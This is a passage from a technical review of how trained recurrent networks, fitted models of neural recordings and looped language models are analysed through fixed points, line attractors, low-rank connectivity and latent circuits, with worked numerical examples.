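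Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 flip-flop networks of various designs. A classifier could identify a network's design from its distances to the other networks when those distances were based on shape, but it did little better than chance with DSA distances, which were nearly all close to zero. They also simulated three decision-making systems, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single attractor, and chose the inputs so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable. DSA still distinguished the systems, because noise pushed individual trials off the average path and how they returned depended on the flow.

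However, DSA does not separate a system's own dynamics from its inputs. *InputDSA* points out that two similar systems can look different if they receive different inputs, and proposes a version of DSA that accounts for the inputs. The problem matters for brain areas, whose inputs experimenters rarely know.

### What makes networks agree

Other studies have found less agreement among trained networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types. Yamaguti and Nakamura found several internal structures among networks trained to switch rhythms, and recommend checking any mechanism across many training runs.

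Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked what determines how much solutions vary. They trained 3,400 plain RNNs on four tasks: the flip-flop, sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each condition, they compared 50 networks in three ways. They measured differences in dynamics by the average DSA distance, and differences in weights after reordering the units to match as well as possible. For behavior, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when a trial or delay lasted twice as long as in training. The effects were as follows:

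| What increases | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Shrink | Grow | Shrink |
| Feature learning | Shrink | Grow | Grow |
| Network size | Shrink | Shrink | Shrink |
| Regularization | Shrink | Shrink | Shrink |

Feature learning is the extent to which a network's internal activity is reshaped by training instead of relying on the random patterns it started with. The researchers held feature learning constant when they varied network size, because larger networks tend to learn fewer features in ordinary training, which can make their dynamics vary more.

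Making the task more complex made the networks' dynamics more alike, whether the change was more input and output channels, a longer delay or an additional required output. This supports Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions. If they are right, a network trained on a demanding task is a better guide to the brain than one trained on a simple task.

The result for regularization is more ambiguous. Researchers choose the penalties, as they did for the networks trained to drive muscles, so the agreement may reflect that choice rather than the task. The measure of dynamics also doesn't show whether two networks use different mechanisms or variants of the same one. Huang and colleagues suggest studying tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions as a next step.

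*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) poses a more direct challenge. It trains networks one after another on the same task and penalizes each new network if a linear combination of the earlier networks' activity can predict its own. The later networks still solved the tasks, but instead of using fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds, they kept the information in patterns of activity that changed throughout the trial. Some did better than standard networks under difficult conditions that were not part of training.

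Standard training therefore tends to produce the fixed points that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found widely, but the tasks do not require them. Whether brains share that tendency is an empirical question, and the differences between Pagan's rats suggest that even animals of one species may solve the same task in different ways.

### Fitting a network to the recordings

Researchers can also train a network to reproduce the recorded activity itself instead of to perform the task, then analyze the fitted network in place of the brain. LFADS, the method that Suresh and colleagues applied to grasping, does this with two main parts. The first estimates a starting state and any inputs during the trial from the recorded spikes. The second is an RNN that runs forward from that state and produces a firing rate for every neuron. Training adjusts both parts to make the recorded spikes as probable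 as possible under these rates. Other researchers fit piecewise-linear RNNs, the kind that Eisenmann and colleagues analyzed, because they can calculate the fixed points of these networks exactly.

*JEDI* (2026) addresses recordings that span many tasks or conditions. A single set of recurrent weights may not suit every task or condition, but separate models would miss what they have in common. A second network therefore generates the recurrent weights for each trial from a short list of numbers called a context vector. Training adjusts the context vectors and the second network together until the resulting RNNs reproduce the recorded activity. Similar trials get similar context vectors, and researchers can examine each trial's RNN.

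Because nobody knows the true dynamics of a brain area, researchers check these methods on simulated recordings. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated recordings from networks trained on tasks, and measures of how well a fitted model recovers their known dynamics. *JEDI* followed the benchmark's protocol in its test on a multitask network. The fitted model reproduced the network's activity with an R² of 0.94, and its fixed points closely resembled the network's own in plots.

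Another of *JEDI*'s tests shows that the method can misrepresent the effect of an external input as the effect of recurrent connections. The researchers drove a simulated network of 200 units with sine waves of 1 to 10 cycles per second. As the frequency rose, the eigenvalues of the inferred recurrent weights spread out along the imaginary axis, which corresponds to faster rotation. The researchers count this as a success, but the simulated network's recurrent weights were the same at every frequency, and only its input changed. *JEDI*'s equations have no term for an external input, so the fitted model had to generate the oscillation through its recurrent weights. If motor cortex received a rhythm from elsewhere, such a model would likewise reproduce it through connections within the cortex.

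### A line attractor for aggression

One of the best-known findings from a fitted model concerns fighting in male mice. Stimulating certain neurons in VMHvl, a small part of the hypothalamus, makes a mouse attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. Yet few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in the population's dynamics.

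They used recordings of calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire, from six mice that encountered male intruders. They fitted a switching linear model, which reduces the activity to a few dimensions, divides the recording into periods and gives each type of period its own linear dynamics. Seven or eight dimensions were enough to capture 90% of the variance. In the type of period that contained most of the attacks, one dimension had a time constant of more than 100 seconds, much longer than that of any other dimension.

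Activity along this dimension rose as the encounter escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while the mouse mounted it to assert dominance, and 0.82 while the mouse attacked. The activity stayed high between bouts of fighting and decayed slowly after the intruder left. When a second intruder arrived, the state briefly moved off the line, then returned to nearly the same place. Across 14 mice, those with a longer time constant spent more time attacking (r² = 0.77). Nair and colleagues propose that position along the line represents the intensity of an aggressive state.

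They measured how closely each mouse's dynamics approximated a line attractor with the score

log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. They interpreted any score above zero as evidence for a line attractor. That criterion is too lenient, because τ₁ is by definition at least as long as τ₂, so the score can never be negative. The comparison with a second region is more convincing. In the medial preoptic area, which helps control mating, the scores were close to zero even during fights, so the method doesn't find a line attractor wherever it looks.

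### What unrecorded neurons can hide

A fitted model with one slow dimension can still have the wrong mechanism. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) simulated two networks that add up an input over time. One had a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its activity to the next.

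A chain of units, in which each drives the next, can hold a memory without any slow mode. Suppose the chain has 100 units, each with a time constant of 1, and the first receives a brief pulse. The second unit's activity peaks after 1 time unit, the third's after 2 and the last's after 99. The summed activity of all the units stays close to 1 for most of that time, falls to about half after 100 time units and then decays to zero. Every eigenvalue of the chain's Jacobian is -1, so the chain has nothing like a line attractor, yet the memory lasts about a hundred times longer than it would in a single unit.

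Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a five-dimensional linear model to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a line-attractor score above 6, meaning that the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next slowest. The fitted flow field was roughly right for the network that had a line attractor, but for the chain it showed a line attractor that did not exist.

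A five-dimensional model is too small to contain a long chain, so only a slow mode can give it a long memory. A model fitted to a chain driven by random noise also has a slow mode. The last recorded unit receives slowly changing input from unrecorded units. Its own recent activity predicts that input well, so the fitted model gives the unit strong self-excitation.

Qian and colleagues show that this error depends on the kind of network. If a network has symmetric connections and a line attractor, a model fitted to a small sample will recover the attractor. The error arises from non-normal dynamics, which are common in trained networks and plausible in brains. In nonlinear networks, a model fitted to a partial recording could also have attractors and limit cycles that the full network lacks.

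Nair and colleagues had chosen the smallest model that captured 90% of the variance, a common practice that favors models with few dimensions. Such models can hold long memories only through slow modes, so the result was compatible with a chain, slow input from another brain region, or a real line attractor. They acknowledged that a definitive test would have to disturb the activity directly.

### Pushing the state along the line and off it

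Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried out such a test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Researchers had already perturbed an attractor for planning movements in mouse cortex and a ring attractor for heading in flies, but they had not stimulated the individual neurons behind a continuous attractor in a mammal. The microscope needed for this requires the mouse's head to be fixed, which prevents the mouse from fighting. But many VMHvl neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension were the same for watching and fighting.

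The team recorded VMHvl while a mouse watched a fight, fitted the switching linear model, and identified the neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension and to a faster one. They then removed the fighting mice and used shaped laser light to activate five selected neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. If VMHvl itself maintains a line attractor, the effects of pulses to the slow-dimension neurons should add up and persist. Pulses to the fast-dimension neurons should push the state off the line, and it should then return to where it was.

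Both predictions held. In eight mice, each of the first few pulses to slow-dimension neurons left the population's activity higher than before. In seven mice, pulses to fast-dimension neurons caused only a brief response. When the researchers moved the state along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to its new position on the line, not to the original baseline. Activating neurons outside both dimensions did not move the state along either one. No fight was going on, so a continuing sensory signal cannot explain the persistent activity.

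The activity also spread to neurons the laser had not targeted. When Vinograd and colleagues stimulated single slow-dimension neurons, about 36% of the tested pairs within this group had a stronger influence than any pair linking the slow group to the fast one. Across eight mice, those with stronger influence within the slow group tended to have a longer time constant during the observed fight (r² = 0.87). The strength of this influence did not predict how quickly activity rose when the fight began, which suggests that input from elsewhere drives the rise and local connections help maintain the activity.

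The line attractor is leaky and has limited length. A leaky integrator with a time constant of 100 seconds would retain about 82% of its activity over each 20-second gap between pulses, so its activity should keep rising well beyond three pulses. In the mice, activity stopped rising after the third pulse, and Vinograd and colleagues conclude that the attractor covers only a finite part of state space.

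Their simulations also suggest that slow synapses help activity persist. Networks whose synaptic effects lasted about 20 seconds could reproduce the observed time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, especially with fast inhibition added, but networks with the fast synapses usually assumed in line attractor models could not. A single self-exciting unit shows why slow synapses help. If its activity decays with time constant τ and its self-excitation is w, its memory has a time constant of τ/(1 - w). To reach 100 seconds, a unit with τ = 20 seconds needs w = 0.8, and one with τ = 0.1 seconds needs w = 0.999. If w rises by 1%, the slow unit's memory lengthens to about 104 seconds, but the fast unit's activity grows without limit. Slow chemical signals such as neuropeptides could thus remove much of the need for fine tuning.

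This experiment is strong evidence that VMHvl can maintain and add up activity, but it is less conclusive about how. A sufficiently long chain of neurons could also add up pulses, and each neuron in it would influence the ones after it. A chain that long seems less likely here, given how many slow-group pairs influenced each other and how gradually the activity decayed, but the responses to the pulses alone do not rule it out. The stimulation also caused no obvious change in the behavior of the restrained mice, so the link between position on the line and aggression still rests on correlations and on earlier experiments with much broader stimulation. The flow is also not necessarily permanent. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found a line attractor in the VMHvl of female mice that appears and disappears over the estrous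 cycle.

Identifying a mechanism from recordings is now the weakest step in the argument from trained networks to brains. Researchers can train more networks to measure how far they agree, and direct tests are difficult but can give clear answers, as they did in VMHvl and in the brain-computer interface experiments on motor cortex. A closer fit to the recordings does not solve the problem, because the model that showed a line attractor when the true mechanism was a chain already fitted very well. The problem also affects networks trained on a task, because their main link to the brain is their resemblance to recordings. The line attractor in VMHvl came from a model fitted to the animals' activity, so the successful test of it does not confirm mechanisms proposed from task-trained networks, such as the selection vector in prefrontal cortex.

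## How do a network's connections produce its dynamics?

A line attractor and a feedforward chain can look the same in a model fitted to recordings, even though they are wired very differently. Researchers can be sure of the fixed points in an artificial network, but even there the fixed points describe only the flow, including where the state settles, what it stores and which inputs move it. They don't show which connections produce the flow, because the Jacobian at a fixed point depends on all the recurrent weights at once. Someone who knows only the flow can predict the effect of perturbing the state, but not how the flow would change if a particular set of connections became weaker.

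### A ring in the activity and in the wiring

The link between connections and dynamics is easiest to see where the layout of the neurons mirrors their activity. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, describe the fruit fly's sense of direction as the best-studied case. The activity of the fly's heading neurons stays within a ring of states, and the position on the ring corresponds to the direction the fly is facing. Neuroscientists call such a set of states a neural manifold. The neurons also form a physical ring in the fly's brain. Only a small group of neighboring neurons is active at a time, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns.

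Theorists had proposed a circuit for this more than 20 years before anyone could check it. In their models, neighboring cells excite each other, which keeps the bump going, while broad inhibition prevents a second bump. Two other groups of cells respond to turning. Through connections shifted to one side, one group pushes the bump clockwise and the other pushes it anticlockwise. Researchers later reconstructed the fly's wiring with electron microscopy and found cells connected in this way.

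Models with structured inhibition instead of excitation between neighbors can produce the same ring of states and the same motion along it, so a ring does not imply that neighbors excite each other. Mice also have a ring of heading states, but their heading cells are scattered through the tissue, and nobody yet knows the circuit. For areas where each neuron responds to a mixture of variables, Langdon and colleagues suggest looking for connections between patterns of activity instead of between individual cells. The theory of low-rank networks makes this idea precise.

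### From N units to one variable

A low-rank network is one whose recurrent weights are a sum of a few outer products. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, start with a single one:

J = m nᵀ / N

Here m and n are lists of N numbers, so the connection from unit j to unit i has strength m_i n_j / N. In the rate RNN, the recurrent input to unit i is then

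m_i × (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(x_j)

The sum is the same for every unit. Whatever the network's state, its recurrent input therefore points along m, and n affects only the size and sign of that input. Without external input, any part of the state that does not lie along m decays as e^(-t). What remains is x = κm, where the single number κ measures how strongly the pattern m is active. Substituting this into the equation for the rate RNN gives

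dκ/dt = -κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(m_j κ)

This equation holds for a network of any size, as *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) notes for the general case.

If every entry of m is 1 and every entry of n is 2, the equation becomes

dκ/dt = -κ + 2 tanh(κ)

This is the equation of the one-unit memory with w = 2, so the whole network stores one bit. In a network of 1,000 units, each connection has a strength of 0.002, so removing any one makes almost no difference. The memory depends on the overlap between m and n, which here is mᵀn/N = 2. At the origin, the Jacobian has one eigenvalue of +1, along m, and 999 eigenvalues of -1. The origin is unstable whenever the overlap exceeds 1, even if the entries of m and n vary so much that no two units behave alike.

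Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also add random connections, since real wiring is unlikely to be so orderly. With random connections alone, activity dies out if the connections are weak and becomes chaotic if they are strong. In a network with both parts, the average activity still lies along m, but the random part adds activity in all the other directions and weakens the activity along m. If the two parts are comparable in strength, the units can fluctuate chaotically while the network as a whole still stores its bit. The derivation assumes a large network whose random connections are independent of m and n. Training can violate this assumption, because it adjusts the weights based on the random connections already present.

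### One vector selects inputs and the other shapes the response

The vector n determines which inputs activate the pattern, and m determines what the pattern looks like. They are the left and right eigenvectors of J, respectively, so n plays the same role for this mode as the selection vector does for a line attractor.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use this to design networks by hand. In their simplest task, the network must respond to stimulus A but not stimulus B. They set n equal to the input pattern for A and m equal to the output weights. For example, in a network of four units, let m = (1, 1, -1, -1), and let the input patterns be A = (1, -1, 1, -1) and B = (1, -1, -1, 1). When A arrives, κ settles at about 0.64 and the output, (1/4) Σ m_i tanh(x_i), is 0.29. When B arrives, the contributions to κ cancel and the output is 0. Every unit responds to both stimuli, so recordings from single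 units would not reveal how the network distinguishes the stimuli.

The theory also predicts that if recurrent connections in the brain generate a pattern of activity, two neurons that both contribute strongly to the pattern should be more strongly connected to each other than average. If the pattern merely reflects input from elsewhere, there should be no such relationship. In principle, testing for this relationship could help settle disputes like the one over the source of the rotations in motor cortex. But Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic warn that very weak structure in the connections is enough for a computation, so the relationship could be hard to detect.

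With two outer products, the network has two variables, κ₁ and κ₂, and can perform tasks that depend on context. In one task, stimulus A requires a response in the first context and stimulus B in the second. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic give each variable a lower and an upper stable state, and the network responds when a stimulus pushes one of the variables to its upper state. The context input raises the threshold for the wrong stimulus so that this stimulus no longer triggers the jump. The same design worked for a simplified version of the motion and color task that Mante and colleagues gave to monkeys.

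### Groups of cells and their gain

The number of outer products, called the rank, sets how many variables the network has. The distribution of the entries of m and n across units determines how those variables can behave. Beiran and colleagues treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its entries in these vectors. They describe the points as one or more bell-shaped clouds, each a group of units with similar connection statistics.

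A large network with only one cloud, centered on zero, can have at most two stable fixed points, however high its rank, so it can't produce the eight attractors of the three-bit flip-flop. Instead of stable fixed points, it might have a limit cycle or a continuous attractor such as a ring. In a finite network, the ring usually becomes a slow manifold with two stable points on it. With enough groups, a network of rank R can approximate any flow in R dimensions over a bounded region, given a constant input, but this result doesn't specify how many groups a particular flow needs.

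Groups help because they can saturate at different levels of activity. Suppose half of the units have m = 5 and n = -1, and the other half have m = 1 and n = 6. The equation is then

dκ/dt = -κ - 0.5 tanh(5κ) + 3 tanh(κ)

When κ is near zero, both groups respond, and the first group's negative feedback nearly cancels the second group's positive feedback, so the origin is stable. Once κ passes about 0.19, the first group is close to saturation, so its negative feedback grows little and κ climbs to a second attractor at about 2.46. By symmetry, there is a third at -2.46, so a network with one variable can have three stable states.

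An external input can also saturate a group, which lets context change the flow without changing any weights. Let every unit have m = 1, with n = 1 in one half of the network and n = 3 in the other. With no context input, the two halves together give dκ/dt = -κ + 2 tanh(κ), so the network stores a bit. Now let a context input add 5 to half of the units in the second group and subtract 5 from the rest. Their gain falls to about 0.0002. Their outputs stay near +1 and -1, cancel in the sum and hardly respond to κ. Only the first group still contributes:

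dκ/dt ≈ -κ + 0.5 tanh(κ)

The only fixed point left is 0, so the memory fades. When the context input stops, the network can store a bit again.

The same mechanism can select evidence. If n overlaps with the motion input in one group and with the color input in another, a context input that saturates the color group removes the effect of color on κ. In general, each group's contribution to an input's coupling to κ is the overlap between n and that input within the group, multiplied by the group's average gain.

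In 2022, Dubreuil and colleagues investigated which tasks require distinct groups. According to World Wide's *Neural Selectivity*, they extracted the mechanisms of networks trained on neuroscience tasks. For various tasks, networks needed only enough dimensions and could have a fully random population structure. Tasks that required flexible mappings from inputs to outputs needed several groups, which shaped the flow through changes in gain. One can test whether a low-rank network depends on groups by redrawing every unit's entries from a single cloud with the same overall means and covariances. This removes the groups but keeps the average overlaps, so a network that still performs its task did not need them.

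Flexible tasks probably don't always require separate groups of neurons. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's context-dependent networks had only a single random population, and they switched between responses because context shifted the thresholds between stable states. But their tasks required only a response or no response, and they designed the networks by hand. Groups may be necessary in the solutions that training tends to produce, but not in every possible solution.

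### Finding the working part of ordinary weights

Most trained networks are not low-rank, because training starts from random weights and leaves much of the randomness in place. In 2022, Krause, Cook and colleagues asked in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* whether such networks still use only a small part of their connectivity. They trained networks of 100 tanh units with unrestricted weights on context-dependent integration and on producing sine waves.

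They first rebuilt the weight matrix from its largest principal components. One example network needed 88 components for the context task, and another needed 86 for the sine waves. Adding components did not steadily improve performance. With 60 components, one network made both choices correctly in a particular context, but with 61 it always ended at the same choice. The extra component had changed the flow mainly in the region the state crosses at the start of a trial, and the later dynamics could not correct the error. A component's size was therefore a poor guide to its importance.

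Krause and colleagues instead looked for directions whose removal would most change the network's motion. Removing a direction a from the weight matrix W gives

Ŵ = W - a(aᵀW)

At a state with firing rates r, this changes the recurrent input by a(aᵀWr). The change is largest when a points along Wr, the recurrent input at that state. The researchers repeated this at more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, weighted each direction by its effect and combined them with principal component analysis. They call the resulting directions operative dimensions.

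Weights built from 15 operative dimensions were enough to restore performance on the context task, and 29 dimensions were enough for the sine waves. Performance counted as restored once the error fell to four times that of the full network. This is a fairly lenient standard, but the reduced networks also reproduced the original trajectories closely. Dimensions derived from random states away from the trajectories worked much less well.

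If activity stays within a few dimensions, so does most of the recurrent input. The method looks for the directions of that input, which makes the low number of operative dimensions less surprising. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that this number is closely linked to the dimensionality of the activity. The comparison between contexts is more informative. Operative dimensions from one context worked poorly in the other, whereas those from trials with one choice also worked fairly well for the other choice. This division between contexts matches the separate line attractors that Mante and colleagues found for them. Looking directly at the weights or at single units did not reveal it.

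Operative dimensions depend on which states the analyst samples, and sampling only from average trajectories can miss states that matter on individual trials. Operative dimensions also show only which part of the weights the network uses, not what that part does.

### A small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, try to explain the connections as well as locate them. Their model describes the activity y of many neurons as a mixture of a few nodes x that form a circuit:

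y = Q x

dx/dt = -x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

Here f is the ReLU function, u is the task input and z is the output. The small matrix w_rec holds the connections between nodes. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity across neurons that corresponds to one node, and the columns are orthogonal and of length 1. Fitting adjusts all the matrices together until the circuit both reproduces the recorded activity and performs the task.

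If the fit is good, the circuit's connections should also exist in the large network. Langdon and Engel derive the relationship

Qᵀ W Q ≈ w_rec

where W is the large network's weight matrix, which does not have to be low-rank. They also show how to translate a change in the circuit into a change in the network. Strengthening the connection from node j to node i by δ corresponds to adding δ q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. This is an outer product like m nᵀ, with q_j selecting the activity and q_i determining the response. In a network of four units, suppose that q_i = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and q_j = (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5). Strengthening the circuit's connection by 1 then raises eight weights by 0.25 and lowers the other eight by 0.25. No single weight carries the connection.

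The researchers applied the method to a network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, trained on the motion and color task. They used a circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, color and choice. This circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity. Each motion or color node excited the node for the choice it supported. The node for the motion context inhibited both color nodes, and the node for the color context inhibited both motion nodes. Irrelevant evidence had little effect on the choice because the context nodes suppressed the nodes that represented it.

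The fitting procedure used only activity, so the weights provided an independent check. The entries of QᵀWQ had a correlation of 0.89 with the circuit's connections. Langdon and Engel then tested two of the circuit's predictions by perturbing the large network. When they weakened the pattern of connections corresponding to inhibition from the motion-context node to the color nodes, color began to influence choices in the motion context. When they weakened the pattern that links red to the rightward choice, the network chose right less often in the color context. Both results matched the predictions. These tests are much stronger evidence for the circuit than the quality of the fit.

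Langdon and Engel repeated the analysis on 200 networks trained from different random starts. Multiple fits to the same network gave nearly identical circuits, with a mean correlation of 0.98. Circuits from different networks varied more and fell into three clusters, two of which favored one direction of evidence over the other. Context inhibited irrelevant evidence in all three clusters.

### Suppression and the selection vector

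This seems to contradict Mante and colleagues, who found irrelevant evidence nearly as strong as relevant evidence in both their network and the prefrontal cortex. Part of the disagreement comes from which directions in state space are examined. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read motion from one of their networks, and it decoded motion equally well in both contexts. Stimulating the network along the decoder's direction barely affected its choices, but equally strong stimulation along the circuit's motion direction shifted them in the motion context. This can happen if one unit carries motion evidence in both contexts but has no influence on the choice, while another drives the choice but is silent when motion is irrelevant. A decoder that reads the first unit will miss the suppression in the second.

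The two mechanisms can also be the same mechanism described in two ways. A node that context has inhibited to zero does not respond to small inputs, so its entry in the selection vector is zero. When the context changes and the inhibition stops, the entry becomes nonzero and the selection vector turns. Langdon and Engel found a turning selection vector in their networks, and they conclude that it is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. In those networks, the selection vector describes how a pulse of evidence affects the choice near a fixed point, and the latent circuit identifies the connections that produce this effect.

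But the selection vector can turn even when context doesn't suppress the evidence. In the earlier two-variable example, it turned although the irrelevant pulse still entered the network at full strength. The disagreement is therefore over whether irrelevant evidence stays strong in the patterns of activity that can drive the choice. It doesn't in Langdon and Engel's networks, but training may have encouraged this result by penalizing high firing rates, which favors silencing units the network doesn't need. Suppression also appeared in networks with other activation functions they considered biologically plausible, but Pagan and colleagues had engineered networks that solve the task in other ways.

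For prefrontal cortex, the evidence is weaker. Langdon and Engel fitted latent circuits to Mante's recordings and again found inhibition from context nodes, along with significant suppression of irrelevant motion and color in both monkeys. The model fitted well within the dimensions it used, with an R² of 0.88 for monkey A and 0.76 for monkey F, but those dimensions contained only 11% and 7% of the variance in the recorded activity. When they removed the connections between nodes and fitted the model again, the fit yielded directions with much less suppression, as earlier analyses had. The recordings contain both kinds of direction. Fitting a model that must perform the task through interactions between its nodes will favor directions in which irrelevant evidence is weak, so finding them doesn't establish that the brain uses them.

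Langdon and Engel could not stimulate the monkeys' neurons, so they looked at errors. If suppression prevents irrelevant evidence from influencing the choice, it should be weaker when the monkey errs on trials where motion and color favor different targets. They found this in both contexts and both monkeys. This supports a link between suppression and behavior. But on these error trials the monkey has chosen the target that the irrelevant evidence favors, so any choice-related activity along the same directions could exaggerate the effect. Aoi and colleagues had found that activity still indicated the correct context on most error trials. If both findings are right, the monkeys usually represented the correct context when they erred, but this representation suppressed the irrelevant evidence less effectively.

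## Does fixed-point analysis work on language models?

The networks analyzed so far apply the same weights at every step, but most language models do not. They are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds an update to it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

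Here l is the layer number, and f_l also depends on the states of earlier tokens. A fixed point belongs to a single map, but in a transformer the map changes from layer to layer. Suppose one layer halves a number and adds 1, and the next halves it and adds 3. The first layer leaves 2 unchanged, but the second turns it into 4. The stack also ends after a few dozen layers, so a state has no long run in which to settle. An analyst can still linearize any one layer, but its eigenvalues don't predict what happens later because the next layer has a different Jacobian.

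### Treating depth as time

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked at what researchers can still measure if they treat depth as time. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 units per token, at two points in each of the model's 32 layers. They ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and analyzed the last token of each.

A typical unit's value at one recording point correlated strongly with its value at the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The distance between successive states, which the researchers call velocity, grew most steeply in the last third of the model. They also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change across layers. The curves made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the layers. They liken these curves to unstable periodic orbits.

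Velocity can be measured literally here, as the size of an update. The high correlations arise partly because each layer adds to the existing value. The orbits are only an analogy, because a periodic orbit is a loop produced by repeating one unchanging rule, and a transformer has no such rule. The plot also turns clockwise whenever a value rises and falls, because the point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. Any smooth fluctuation could therefore produce more turns than its shuffled version, so rotation alone is weak evidence for a mechanism, as it is in motor cortex.

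Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the model's state to various points on the plane of the first two principal components and let the remaining layers run. After a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, the state tended to return towards its usual path, but after a displacement at layer 0 or 31, it often ended up far away. They call this behavior attractor-like. It shows that some stretches of layers compensate for a disturbance, but each layer acts only once, so nothing keeps drawing the state back as an attractor would. The displacements were also drastic, since they erased all the state's components outside the plane. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time.

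### Language models with a loop

A looped language model applies one block of layers repeatedly before it predicts the next token. This lets it spend more computation on a problem without writing out intermediate steps. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Its first two layers turn the text into a representation e, a block of four layers then updates a state s again and again, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. The loop is

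s_i = R(e, s_(i-1))

The state starts as random noise. The number of loops varied during training and averaged 32, which corresponds to a depth of 132 layers.

Since e stays constant during the loops, Huginn's block is an RNN with a constant input, and its time steps are loops instead of words. It therefore meets the conditions for fixed-point analysis, and each text has its own fixed points s*. But the state is large, with 5,280 numbers per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a state space of more than five million dimensions.

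Supplying e at every loop, called input injection, helps the loop settle at a point that depends on the input. For example, a number that follows the rule s → s/2 + e settles at 2e, whereas one that starts at e and follows s → s/2 settles at 0 for every input. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), looped transformers without injection also easily reach attracting fixed points, but these points don't depend on the input.

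Geiping and colleagues followed the states of individual tokens through the loops and found that some did not converge. On prompts that required numerical reasoning, some states orbited, and others, which they called sliders, kept drifting in one direction. The researchers suggested that the model might be doing numerical computation by rotating shapes in its state space.

### How often the states settle

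Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, checked how common such behavior is. They ran four models for 128 loops on 256 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math problems, and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. Three of the models settled quickly:

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Typical loops in training | Input injection | Settles |
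|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | No |

Running a model forwards finds only attractors, so this procedure would miss saddles like those in the flip-flop network.

Blayney and colleagues then classified every token in the GSM8K test set. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle. With the long system prompt Geiping and colleagues used for their plots of orbits, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. With meaningless padding of the same length instead, the share was 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase. The exact rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose by eye. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its final state in 90%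 of the loops, so a small oscillation would count as a fixed point.

A settled state still changes within each loop. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer block halves a number and adds 3, and the second subtracts 2. A state of 2 becomes 4 after the first layer and 2 again after the second, so the block has a fixed point at 2. Blayney and colleagues prove that each layer in a settled loop has its own fixed point, meaning that its output is the same on every loop. They also prove that its attention pattern, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token, must settle too.

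They also found that each loop tends to go through the same stages as an entire ordinary transformer. In Ouro, for example, the spread of attention over earlier tokens rises and falls within a loop much as it does from the first layer to the last in a standard Llama model. Huginn's stages, however, did not match those of any ordinary model that they knew of. These findings describe the kind of processing that happens at each point in the loop, but not what the model computes.

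To test what stability contributes, Blayney and colleagues took a 140-million-parameter version of Parcae and replaced the part that carries the state from one loop to the next with multiplication by a single number, ρ. They trained each version on up to 16 loops and ran it for up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the model's predictions stayed about as good after more than 16 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

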